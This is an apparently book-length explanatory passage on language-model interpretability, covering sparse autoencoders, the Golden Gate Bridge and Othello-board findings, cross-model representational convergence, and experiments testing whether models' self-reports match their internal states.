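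Probing requires the researcher to decide in advance what to look for, while a sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate features. It is meant to deal with superposition, in which a layer appears to represent many more features than it has neurons. Each feature is then a direction spread over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. This works because any one text involves only a few features.

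The autoencoder is a separate network, which researchers train on activations from one layer. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list z, most of whose entries should be zero, and then rebuilds x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the W's and b's. The training program tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

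L = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The rest is a penalty that grows with the entries of z, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three features: "bridge" as the direction (1, 0), "cat" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "physics" as (−0.5, −0.87). A text about a bridge produces x = (2, 0). If the encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, it gets 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into z = (2, 0, 0). The decoder adds up the directions in those amounts and gets (2, 0) back. The error is zero, and with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.2. Using z = (3, 1, 1) would rebuild x just as well, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. Its loss is 0.5, so the penalty favours the first z, in which only "bridge" is active.

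The penalty also distorts the result slightly, since z = (1.95, 0, 0) has a loss of 0.1975, lower than the loss for the correct amount. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies the method without the penalty to a network trained on recordings of neural activity. It keeps only the k largest entries of z and sets the others to zero.

After training, a researcher or another language model reads the texts that make a given entry of z largest and names the corresponding feature. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether the language model uses the feature. They can add the feature's direction to the activations (steering), replace a component's activations with their average over many texts (ablation), or copy activations from one run into another (patching).

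| Method | What a success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | the activations contain the information | whether the model uses it |
| Sparse autoencoder | a recurring pattern fits a name | whether the name is right, and whether the model uses the pattern |
| Intervention | changing the pattern changes the output | whether the pattern works the same way when nobody interferes |

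### A feature for a bridge

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to references to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages, to indirect descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", and to pictures of the bridge. It reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. Claude normally said it had no physical form when asked, but with the feature held at this level, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

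"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and photographs of it, and that makes Claude keep bringing up the bridge when held at ten times its usual maximum. A network that linked only written words could not respond to a photograph, so the finding is good evidence that Claude has more than words. It is hardly any evidence that Claude has more than associations between concepts, because a network of associated concepts could behave the same way. In Collins and Loftus's theory of spreading activation, the nodes are concepts, and a node for the bridge could receive activation from "bridge", from "SF" or from a picture. If someone held that node at ten times its usual level, every topic would lead back to the bridge.

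In 2025, Tarng and colleagues described another feature that is a little harder to explain by association. It became active for descriptions of eyes in several languages, for the colon in the face ":)", and for lines of code that draw eyes. A colon is related to eyes only when it stands for them, so the feature must depend on the text around the colon.

### The opposite of small

Anthropic researchers also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that the three languages largely shared the features for smallness and for the request for an opposite. Together these activated features for largeness, while other features tracked which language to answer in. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model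 gave a synonym for "small". When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the word for "cold".

In a network of unlabelled links, "small" leads to both "large" and "tiny", and nothing marks one as an opposite and the other as a synonym. An associationist can treat "opposite" as another cue, so that the model answers "large" because both "small" and "opposite" lead to it. That could be enough for such a familiar pair, but it doesn't explain why the model has a component that can be exchanged to turn opposites into synonyms in all three languages. Collins and Loftus's labelled links fit this better, since changing the label changes which link the model follows.

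### Copying words and copying meanings

Studies of attention heads give more detailed evidence that models separate a concept from what they do with it. These heads move information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Some copy token by token. If "Jordan" followed "Michael" earlier in a text, they make "Jordan" more likely after the next "Michael". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) looked for heads that copy whole words in four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

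A model may receive the bird name "waxwing", for example, as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers gave the model a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeated the random tokens, so that the model should copy the name next. They took each head's output at the point just before the second "w", patched it into a run in which the first half of the text was different, and measured whether this made "ax" more likely after "w". A head that makes "ax" more likely must carry information about more than the next token, "w". Some heads did, and their effects were at least three times as large as any head's effect on strings of random tokens, so they weren't just copying several tokens at once.

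To see what the heads were for, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and had them produce a parallel list, such as translations or exact copies. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the two kinds of head had these effects:

| Heads ablated | Translations, synonyms, antonyms | Copying nonsense | Copying English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept heads | much worse | little change | little change |
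| Token heads | little change | fails | little change |

The model can still copy ordinary words after losing either route because it can use the other one. Results were similar in two other models but less clear in Pythia. The separation was also weaker for single-token words.

When Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, Llama-2 paraphrased it. Llama-3 rewrote a short program as a more compact one that does the same thing. They compare this with a patient who, after a brain injury, read the word "canary" as "parrot". Association could explain the patient's error, since canaries and parrots are both familiar pet birds. The rewritten program is harder to explain that way, because most programs associated with the original would not give the same result.

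In a further experiment, researchers took the outputs of the concept heads while the model was translating the Spanish word for "child" into Italian. When they patched these outputs into a run in which the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese, it wrote the Chinese word for "child". Patching a different set of heads changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. A network of word associations might well link the Spanish word to the Italian and Chinese ones, but it would not have separate components for the concept and the relation to follow. These experiments only cover single words and short names, so they don't establish how a model represents a claim such as "Audrey wronged Max".

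### An Othello board in the activations

Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on transcripts of Othello games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Othello players trap each other's discs between two of their own, and every trapped disc changes colour. A disc can change colour several times during a game, so the list of moves doesn't directly reveal what is on the board. Nevertheless, the model nearly always produced a legal next move, even when its training data excluded all games with a particular opening move, which make up a quarter of all possible games.

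Simple probes for "black" and "white" failed to recover the board from the activations, while small neural networks succeeded, with error rates as low as 1.7%. The jet-stream objection could therefore still apply. Nanda and colleagues (2023) then used simple probes for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, and these read every square almost perfectly. Both groups also edited the activations to change the board they represented, for example by switching a disc's colour, and the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

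A pure association network would choose moves that often follow the preceding ones, so it would make many illegal moves in unfamiliar games. It would also have no internal board to edit. This is the strongest of these findings against "only associations", although the model doesn't always rely on its board. It used the board less consistently towards the end of a game, and other researchers have found many local shortcuts in the model, including neurons that track how far the game has progressed.

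The board state encoded in the activations doesn't determine what the model's symbols refer to, either. Othello's starting position looks the same when the board is rotated 180 degrees, so replacing every square in a legal game's transcript with the one diagonally across the centre produces another legal game. If the transcripts consist of random legal moves, nothing in them determines which corner is A1. Even a perfect representation of the board would leave that open, just as evenly spaced hues leave open which one is red.

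### Do different models end up with the same concepts?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow and learn from more data, whether they learn from text, pictures or sound. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If a language model and a vision model arranged concepts in the same way, that would suggest that the arrangement comes from the world and not only from how people use words.

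Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) re-examined the evidence in *Back into Plato's Cave*. Huh and colleagues had used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten images that the vision model represented as most similar, and they did the same for each caption with the language model. The score is the share of these neighbours that the two models have in common. In Huh and colleagues' study, better language models had higher scores. For one pair of models, Koepke and colleagues got a score of 0.135, which means the models shared 1.35 neighbours out of ten on average, compared with about 0.1 out of ten by chance.

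When Koepke and colleagues searched among 15 million images and captions instead, the same pair shared only 0.08 of ten neighbours on average, or 0.8%. Two text models or two image models still shared 35% to 62%. In a collection this large, the closest match to a car might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. The score stayed stable when the neighbourhood always covered 1% of the collection, which is 150,000 neighbours out of 15 million items. The models therefore represent broad categories similarly but differ in which items are closest together within them. Longer captions raised the score only up to 100 to 250 words, so details missing from the captions don't fully explain the difference.

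Other studies reach different conclusions about how far vision and language models converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the models converge on which items are related, both among close neighbours and across the whole collection, but much less on the exact distances between items. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) is more favourable to the hypothesis. It found that what the models share includes subtle distinctions that match human judgments.

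Networks can also be similar because of their architecture or training data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models using CKA, a measure of overall similarity that equals 1 for a perfect match. Models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained ones scored 0.612, so a high score may reflect a shared architecture. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models of different modalities learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their training examples are related by the same underlying states of the world. Ordinary next-word prediction doesn't meet that condition. A text model with 109 million parameters was trained on the text accompanying web images, using a method designed to meet the condition. It agreed with vision models better than a language model 660 times its size did.

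### Moving vectors from one model to another

Jha and colleagues (2025) translated between models' spaces without any paired examples. They used cycle consistency, which requires that a vector translated into the other space and back returns to where it started. This condition alone can't identify the right translation, because turning a hue circle by 90 degrees and back also returns every hue to its place. The translation must also use the uneven shape of the two spaces, as in the matching of 93 colours by Kawakita and colleagues. Koepke and colleagues warn that such demonstrations come from restricted settings and don't scale to realistic collections of images and text.

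The most direct evidence comes from Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They used 1,446 words to find a rotation from the directions in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, to those in Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. Then they subtracted Llama's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant", rotated the result and added it to Qwen3-VL's activations for a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL answered that the photograph showed an elephant.

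The position of the change mattered too. When the researchers steered only one half of a picture containing two dogs, Qwen3-VL reported the new animal in that half alone in 92% of tests, compared with 0.05% without steering. This is difficult to explain if the text model's vectors contain only word associations, though Qwen3-VL had itself learned from text paired with images.

Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the experiment with image classifiers that had never processed text. A rotated word vector raised the odds of the right category about twentyfold, but it changed the classifier's scores only 23% as much as the classifier's own vector did. Two-thirds of the effect was shared with closely related categories, so the direction for one kind of dog might mostly represent dogs in general. People had also chosen the 1,000 categories that the classifiers learned, so human concepts still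 shaped these networks.

### A cue to "see"

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, found that the prompt affects how closely a language model's representations resemble those of vision and audio models. They gave text-only Qwen3 models a caption and had them continue it for 128 tokens. The prompt told the model to imagine seeing the scene, told it to imagine hearing the scene, or did neither. They averaged the activations over the continuation and compared each caption's nearest neighbours with those in a vision model and an audio model. In the largest model, the instruction to imagine seeing made the representations more similar to the vision model's and less similar to the audio model's, and the instruction to imagine hearing did the reverse.

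One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without a cue, the model wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a species of lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When cued to see, the model wrote about fried rice, omelette and toppings, and the nearest neighbours were other foods. Removing sensory words from the continuations made the match worse. Adding random visual words to the captions also made it worse, so the details had to suit the scene.

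These results give no reason to think that the model sees the rice, although the paper's title suggests perception. A simpler explanation is that the cue changed what the model wrote, and the researchers measured its activations while it was writing. Before the model had written anything, the cue did not improve the match. The finding still matters because it means the model had learned facts about how a dish looks that its ordinary continuation didn't express. It also supports Sotala's point that an unusual prompt can bring out different aspects of a concept.

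### Agreement without a shared referent

Even perfect convergence wouldn't establish reference. If externalists are right, the words of two identical models could refer to different things because their training texts had different histories, as on Putnam's Twin Earth. Conversely, Luke and a historian of mathematics both refer to Peano, although what they believe about him barely overlaps.

Newman's objection also applies. Murphy and Brostow found their rotation by telling a program that each of 1,446 words in one model corresponds to the same word in the other. The rotation also matched new words, such as "dog" and "elephant", so the result isn't trivial. But they supplied the initial correspondence, and they already knew what the words meant.

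Convergence is more useful for answering Williams's question of whether a model succeeds because it matches the world or only because it matches the text. An image classifier doesn't learn the statistics of text, so a structure it shares with a language model is unlikely to come from those statistics alone. But the agreement is coarse, so it is much stronger evidence that language models have learned the world's broad categories from text than that they have learned its finer details.

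### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings of this kind to argue against the view that language models only match patterns of words. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, an idea with wide support among philosophers, and divide it into three tiers:

| Tier | What the model has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | a feature that unites different appearances of one thing | the Golden Gate Bridge feature |
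| State of the world | connections between features that match the facts | knowing that Marie Curie was a physicist; the Othello board |
| Principled | a compact procedure that covers many facts | modular addition |

The example of principled understanding comes from a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on sums modulo 113, in which totals start again from zero when they reach 113. So 55 + 71 = 13. The network soon got all its training sums right but still failed on new ones, as if it had memorised a table. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the new sums right too. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle. To add a and b, it scored every possible answer c by combining values of

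cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five different values of k. When c is correct, every cosine is 1. With k = 1, the wrong answer 12 also scores 0.998, but with k = 50 it would score −0.94. Combining several values of k therefore singles out 13.

The network had replaced something like Chen and colleagues' stored table with something like their equation. This is excellent evidence of a general procedure, but the network did nothing else. The researchers also penalised large weights during training, which made the network more likely to discard memorised answers. Larger models combine procedures like this with memorised facts and shortcuts, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". For example, researchers found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd. The circuit competes with a mechanism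 that responds to the content of the premises, and this kind of competition may be why a model can state a rule about rhymes and then break it.

The middle tier is the easiest to dismiss as mere association. In Beckmann and Queloz's simplified account of how a model recalls a fact, a large weight connects a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to a feature for being in San Francisco. Hume would have recognised this as a link between two ideas. To count as knowledge of a fact, the link needs to behave like a claim. For instance, it should switch off when the text is about 1900, before the bridge existed. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that models may do this, but they know of no test of it. The Othello board is much better evidence for this tier, because each square's state changes with the game and constrains which moves are legal.

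### What the methods can get wrong

A probe can find information that a model never uses, as the letter probes discussed earlier may have done. Beckmann and Queloz therefore require a feature to play a causal role in the model's success. The Othello experiments meet that standard well, because the edits were specific and the model's new moves were right for the edited board. The bridge experiment meets it less well. Setting the feature to ten times its normal maximum made Claude give a false answer about itself, which shows that the feature can affect what Claude writes, but not that the feature helps Claude answer ordinary questions about bridges.

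The number of features also depends on how long the researcher makes the autoencoder's list z, because a longer list can split one feature into several. A single "bridge" feature might become separate features for suspension bridges, railway bridges and bridges in songs. A general feature can also fail to activate on some of its cases because a more specific feature activates instead. Counting features is therefore a poor way to measure conceptual understanding. It matters more whether the model treats the different cases alike when it draws conclusions, which is a question about conceptual role.

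Untrained networks pose a more serious problem for naming features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic measures of feature interpretability don't distinguish trained language models from ones with random weights. A network with random weights has learned nothing about bridges, but its input is still human writing, and some of the patterns in that writing can survive being processed by those weights. A feature's sensible name is therefore weak evidence that training produced a concept.

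As a control, Murphy and Brostow gave the inner layers of their language models random weights but kept the trained vectors for output words. The similarity between models fell from 0.78 to 0.57, so learned processing accounts for only part of the original figure. A similar control would strengthen claims about individual features. It matters less for the Othello and translation results, which depend on a trained model producing a specific correct answer after an edit.

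Researchers supply the labels for a model's features. They first searched the Othello model for "black" and "white", which made its representation of the board look more complicated than it did when others tried "mine" and "yours". A model may also have useful features for which people have no word, and researchers who expect human concepts could give them misleading names. Even a label that fits every known case doesn't give the feature a referent. Someone who already knew the Golden Gate Bridge gave its name to a pattern of numbers. To explain how the pattern itself could be about the bridge, Beckmann and Queloz rely on the kind of account that Coelho Mollo and Millière give, in which training selects a state because it carries information about something in the world. An autoencoder can help researchers identify that state, but it can't help them establish why training preserved it.

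## Do models' reports match their internal states?

Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The circuit they traced in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* worked differently. One path through the network estimated the total, while another computed only its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Later features combined the two results into 95, and no step corresponded to carrying a 1.

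Claude's answer is a good description of how schools teach addition, which it probably learned from text explaining the subject. It learned to do sums in a different way, by getting better at predicting their answers, and nothing in that training required its method to match its description.

People make similar mistakes. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, then showed them the one they had rejected. Many didn't notice the switch, and some gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. But a person who is wrong about why she chose a face may still be right that she is thinking about faces. Similarly, a model could be wrong about how it reached an answer but right about which concepts were active at the time. Most experiments on model introspection test the simpler ability to report active concepts.

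### Answers about grammar

Philosophers say a system has privileged access to its own states if it can learn about them in a way that outsiders can't. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested models for this kind of access in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*.

One study tested 21 open language models on grammar in two ways. A language model assigns every sentence a probability, so a researcher can check whether it assigns a higher probability to "The keys to the cabinet are here" than to "The keys to the cabinet is here". The researcher can also ask the model which sentence is grammatical. Both methods usually gave the right answer. But a model could answer the question correctly by using what it has learned about English grammar, without drawing on its own probabilities.

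Song and colleagues compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of other models. If model A's answers matched its own probabilities on 80 of 100 pairs, and also matched those of a very similar model B on 80, they would show no sign of privileged access. If they matched A's probabilities on 90 pairs and B's on only 80, they would contain something specific to A. The researchers found no such advantage, either for grammar or for predicting the next word.

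This is good evidence that models don't normally use their own probabilities when they answer questions about language, but weaker evidence that they can't. Whether a sentence is grammatical is a question about English, and a person asked it wouldn't report how surprised she was by the last word. Very similar models also differ on few sentences, so there are few cases where privileged access could be detected. Researchers can avoid that problem by changing a model's internal state themselves while keeping its text the same.

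### Injecting a concept

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for "bread", he gave Claude the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations just before its answer. He then subtracted the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The difference should represent bread rather than the act of answering a request.

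If activations had three numbers instead of thousands, those for bread might be (4, 1, 3) and the average (2, 1, 2). Subtracting the average gives the vector (2, 0, 1). Injecting it at strength 2 adds (4, 0, 2) to the activations at a chosen layer, so (1, 5, 2) becomes (5, 5, 4). Lindsey told Claude that a researcher could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one. The injection began just before the question and continued while Claude answered.

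He set four criteria for counting an answer as introspective:

| Criterion | What it requires | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | the description is true | Claude's account of carrying the 1 |
| Grounding | a different state would have led to a different description | "I am a transformer-based language model", learned in training |
| Internality | the model doesn't work out its state from its own output | a steered model notices that it keeps mentioning the sea |
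| Metacognitive representation | the model registers that it is in the state before it says so | "I am thinking about", followed by whatever word the injection makes likely |

The last criterion explains why Lindsey asked a yes-or-no question. If an injection makes "love" more likely, a model can complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having noticed anything. A tendency to say "love" less easily explains why the model would answer that yes, it detects an injected thought. Lindsey regards this as only indirect evidence, and he didn't show that the model represents its own state as a state.

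### One time in five

At the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and at the best strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. To count as a success, it had to say that it detected a thought before naming the concept, and then name it correctly. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. (A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of such a clean record, so the rate is low but not necessarily zero.)

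In some failures, the injected concept affected the answer without the model recognising it. After an injection of "ocean", Claude denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". At high strengths, the concept dominated the answer, and an injection of "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". With injections into some later layers, Claude noticed the concept only after writing the word. It wrote that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", then remarked that this was odd. That remark fails the internality criterion because Claude could have noticed the oddity by reading its own sentence.

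Lindsey tested whether the injections simply made Claude more inclined to say yes. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Claude didn't say yes more often. He also tested whether Claude said yes because that was the easiest way to bring up the injected concept, such as bread. When he changed the prompt to let Claude discuss any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

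Two other results suggest that detecting an injection and identifying it are partly separate. Random vectors led Claude to report an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were much larger than the concept vectors. Reversed concept vectors prompted such reports about as well as the originals, but the words Claude gave for them, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no discernible pattern.

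Claude also needed to know what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers showed any sign of introspection. Models trained only to predict text did no better on the original task than their rate of false alarms would explain, so the successes seem to depend on later training.

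### The parts nobody can check

Lindsey could verify that there had been an injection and what it was about, but not the other details in Claude's reports, which he suspects Claude embellished. When Claude detected "constellations", it also wrote of Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly". It described an injected vector for text in capitals as overly intense and standing out unnaturally. After some injections, it claimed emotional reactions. The prompt had told Claude that someone might put thoughts into its mind, and Claude could have drawn on the many ways people have written about intruding thoughts.

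A single answer can therefore contain a word that depends on the injected state and a descriptive sentence that doesn't. This matters for Sotala's transcript, which is almost entirely description. Even if some of what Claude wrote about Finland depended on an internal state, we still wouldn't know which adjectives did.

Another of Lindsey's experiments has the advantage of not mentioning injected thoughts. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation as if Claude had written it, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called it an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as its own if he had injected the vector for bread into its activations before that point. The text was the same in both cases, so Claude's answer must have depended on its earlier activations. Access to those activations can also mislead, since Claude claimed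 an intention that Lindsey had put there, similar to how some of Johansson's participants defended a choice they hadn't made.

### Removing the concept before asking

In the main experiment, Lindsey was still injecting the concept while Claude answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) stopped the injection before asking the model about it. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model, and injected a concept only while it processed the first turn of a conversation, both sides of which they had written in advance. Any later trace of the concept had to come from the keys and values the model had stored while processing that turn.

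By default, the model almost never answered "yes", and an injection raised the probability of that answer only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could have access to its earlier states, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect on average, so the model wasn't responding to just any disturbance.

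The researchers also gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, in shuffled order, along with the option that there had been no injection. The nine included cats, bread, love, death, truth and programming. Because the answer was a number, a lingering tendency to write about cats couldn't produce the right one. They measured success by mutual information:

MI = Σ P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

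Here P(i, j) is the probability that the researchers injected concept i and the model picked j. If the model always picked correctly, the result would be log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. If it always picked "programming", it would be right whenever they injected programming, but the result would be 0 because its answer would carry no information about which concept they injected.

The result ranged from 0.52 to 1.66 bits over 24 versions of the prompt. If nine concepts were equally likely, 0.52 bits of information would narrow them down to about six, and 1.66 bits to about three. The model had therefore retained some information about which concept it was, but far from all of it. With the best prompt, it identified programming almost every time, death 89% of the time and truth 86%, but never cats or bread.

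Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read these figures from layer 62 of 64, not from the answers the model would have given. They used the logit lens, which takes the model's final step, turning activations into word scores, and applies it to an earlier layer. They also left the "no injection" option out of the calculation. The information faded in the last two layers. So the experiment is better evidence that the model has the information in a form close to an answer than that it can report it.

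The cause of this suppression is uncertain. In another model, Macar and colleagues (2026) removed a direction in the activations associated with refusing requests, and detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. If the same mechanism suppresses detection in other models, a model's denial may reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself more than what it has access to.

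This model was most accurate (84%) when meaningless filler text preceded a vague question about whether some concept seemed "salient". The document that improved its accuracy made Llama-3.3-70B less accurate, and Llama then claimed to detect an injection in 97% of the trials without one. Testing a single model with a single prompt could therefore have led to very different conclusions, depending on which model and prompt were chosen.

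### Noticing a change or knowing a state?

Critics have proposed simpler explanations. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that detection is largely independent of content, so a model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found that models can't reliably distinguish an injection into their activations from a matching change to the input text. If so, models may detect anomalies in general, without any special access to their own internal states.

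The nine-concept test is evidence against an alarm as the whole explanation, because an alarm can't identify the injected concept as "programming". But an alarm could work alongside another mechanism. The injected concept may simply persist in the stored numbers, where later processing reads it much as it would read a word in the text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this possibility, and claim only that the model can report what someone did to it, not that it monitors its own states. They also point out that changing the input changes the activations, so a model that confuses a changed input with directly changed activations may still have access to its state and be wrong only about the cause.

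In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that produce such reports. They gave three models a text with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of the tokens or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". The researchers used only its first output token, so it could not infer the answer from text it had already written. Guessing among the ten labels would be right 10% of the time.

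| Model | Correct token after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

The scores would probably have been lower for randomly chosen concepts, because the researchers used the 300 that each model had located most accurately in a preliminary round. The averages also include some poor results. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, LLaMA wrongly named a token in 87% of runs without an injection.

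The researchers found that "gate" attention heads in the middle layers largely control whether the model reports a change, while one or two "router" heads in a later layer help select which token it names. They combined the gate heads' output from a run with an injection at one token with the router heads' output from a run with an injection at another. The models named the token from the router heads' run about 38% to 40% of the time and the token from the gate heads' run no more than 5%. When the researchers restored the gate heads' normal output, the models mostly answered "none", even if the router heads' output still carried the injection's location.

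Concepts that models located well and concepts they located badly produced changes of similar size in the gate heads. The two groups differed more in how well those changes lined up with what the heads respond to. A model can therefore fail to report a large change because no later component responds to it.

This is the clearest account so far of how a change inside a model can lead the model to report it. But it covers only a very limited kind of self-knowledge, because the models only had to say where the change was, and a simple detector that registers location could do that. Zou and colleagues think that detecting an internal change counts as introspective access if it meets Lindsey's criteria. Singh and colleagues require a separate process that represents the state as the model's own. The experiments can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what counts as introspection.

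### The words a model is ready to say

All these experiments add something foreign to the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) instead examines which of its ordinary representations a model can report, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from a small change to the activations at one layer. Later layers pass the change on, and it makes some words more likely and others less likely, either immediately or further on in the text. In a single text, a change might favour "rugby" only because the sentence was about to name a sport. The researchers therefore averaged the effect over a thousand texts:

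J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation vector at the chosen layer, and h_final is the activation vector at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Each entry of the matrix J gives the average effect of a small change in one number of h on one number of h_final. The matrix W turns final activations into token scores, so the product WJ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The row for "rugby" is the direction in which changing h most increases, on average, the model's tendency to output "rugby" at that position or a later one.

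The researchers read the lens by listing the tokens whose directions best match the current activations. At most about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. The J-space is their name for the set of activations that can be built from such small combinations.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was near the top of the list of words read from Claude's activations. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount of the "Rugby" direction, Claude answered "Rugby". In another experiment, they injected the "lightning" direction while Claude was reading a question about injected thoughts. Claude mentioned lightning only when it came to name the thought, not earlier in its answer, so the direction doesn't make Claude say the word immediately.

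These successes are partly built in, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. They looked for directions that make the model say a word, so it isn't surprising that swapping those directions changes what it says. The more informative test began with concept vectors made by Lindsey's method, which doesn't use the lens. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, scaled both to the same size, and repeated the swap:

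| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| Directions from the lens | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The part inside the J-space makes up only 6% to 7% of a typical concept vector's variance. The rest also carries information about the concept, but the model can hardly report it. When the researchers prevented the rest from re-creating the concept inside the J-space, the effect of the rest in this test fell to zero.

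The researchers' choice of directions can't explain some other results. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude answered "8". "Spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the question nor the answer, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer to "6". The researchers also gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the same way. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

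Claude was therefore using the fact that the text was Spanish in at least two ways, but it could report only one of them. This may also explain the addition example. If the practised routines that produce a sum run mostly outside the J-space, Claude's account of how it added would have to come from somewhere else, such as what it has read about arithmetic. Nobody has shown this for the addition circuit, which researchers traced in a different model.

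The result may also explain the findings about grammar. When Claude was predicting the next word of a passage and that word had to be an adjective, "adjective" didn't appear in the lens, but it did when the researchers asked which part of speech came next. Asking a question can therefore put a fact the model was already using into a form it can report. For the same reason, a reading taken after someone has asked about a state may not show what the model could report before the question. Martorell and Bianchi found this problem with ratings of happiness and interest.

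### Replication and commentary

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations, so it matters whether the results hold for other models. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the results on an openly available model. His account is in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection that Anthropic invited. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. These replications are useful checks of the method but don't cover every experiment on Claude.

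The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of the human brain. On this theory, most of the brain's processing happens in separate, unconscious systems, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can use. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark. They are struck that researchers looking for representations the model can report found ones it also uses for flexible reasoning.

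Dehaene and Naccache also list differences between the brain and the model. People can hold about three or four things in mind, far fewer than 25, though later analysis suggested that the 25 words often describe the same few ideas, perhaps six in total. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, while a language model processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last. And in the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely, or not at all. Anthropic ran another test in response to their comments and found something similar when Claude faced ambiguous evidence, but they still think this needs a fuller demonstration.

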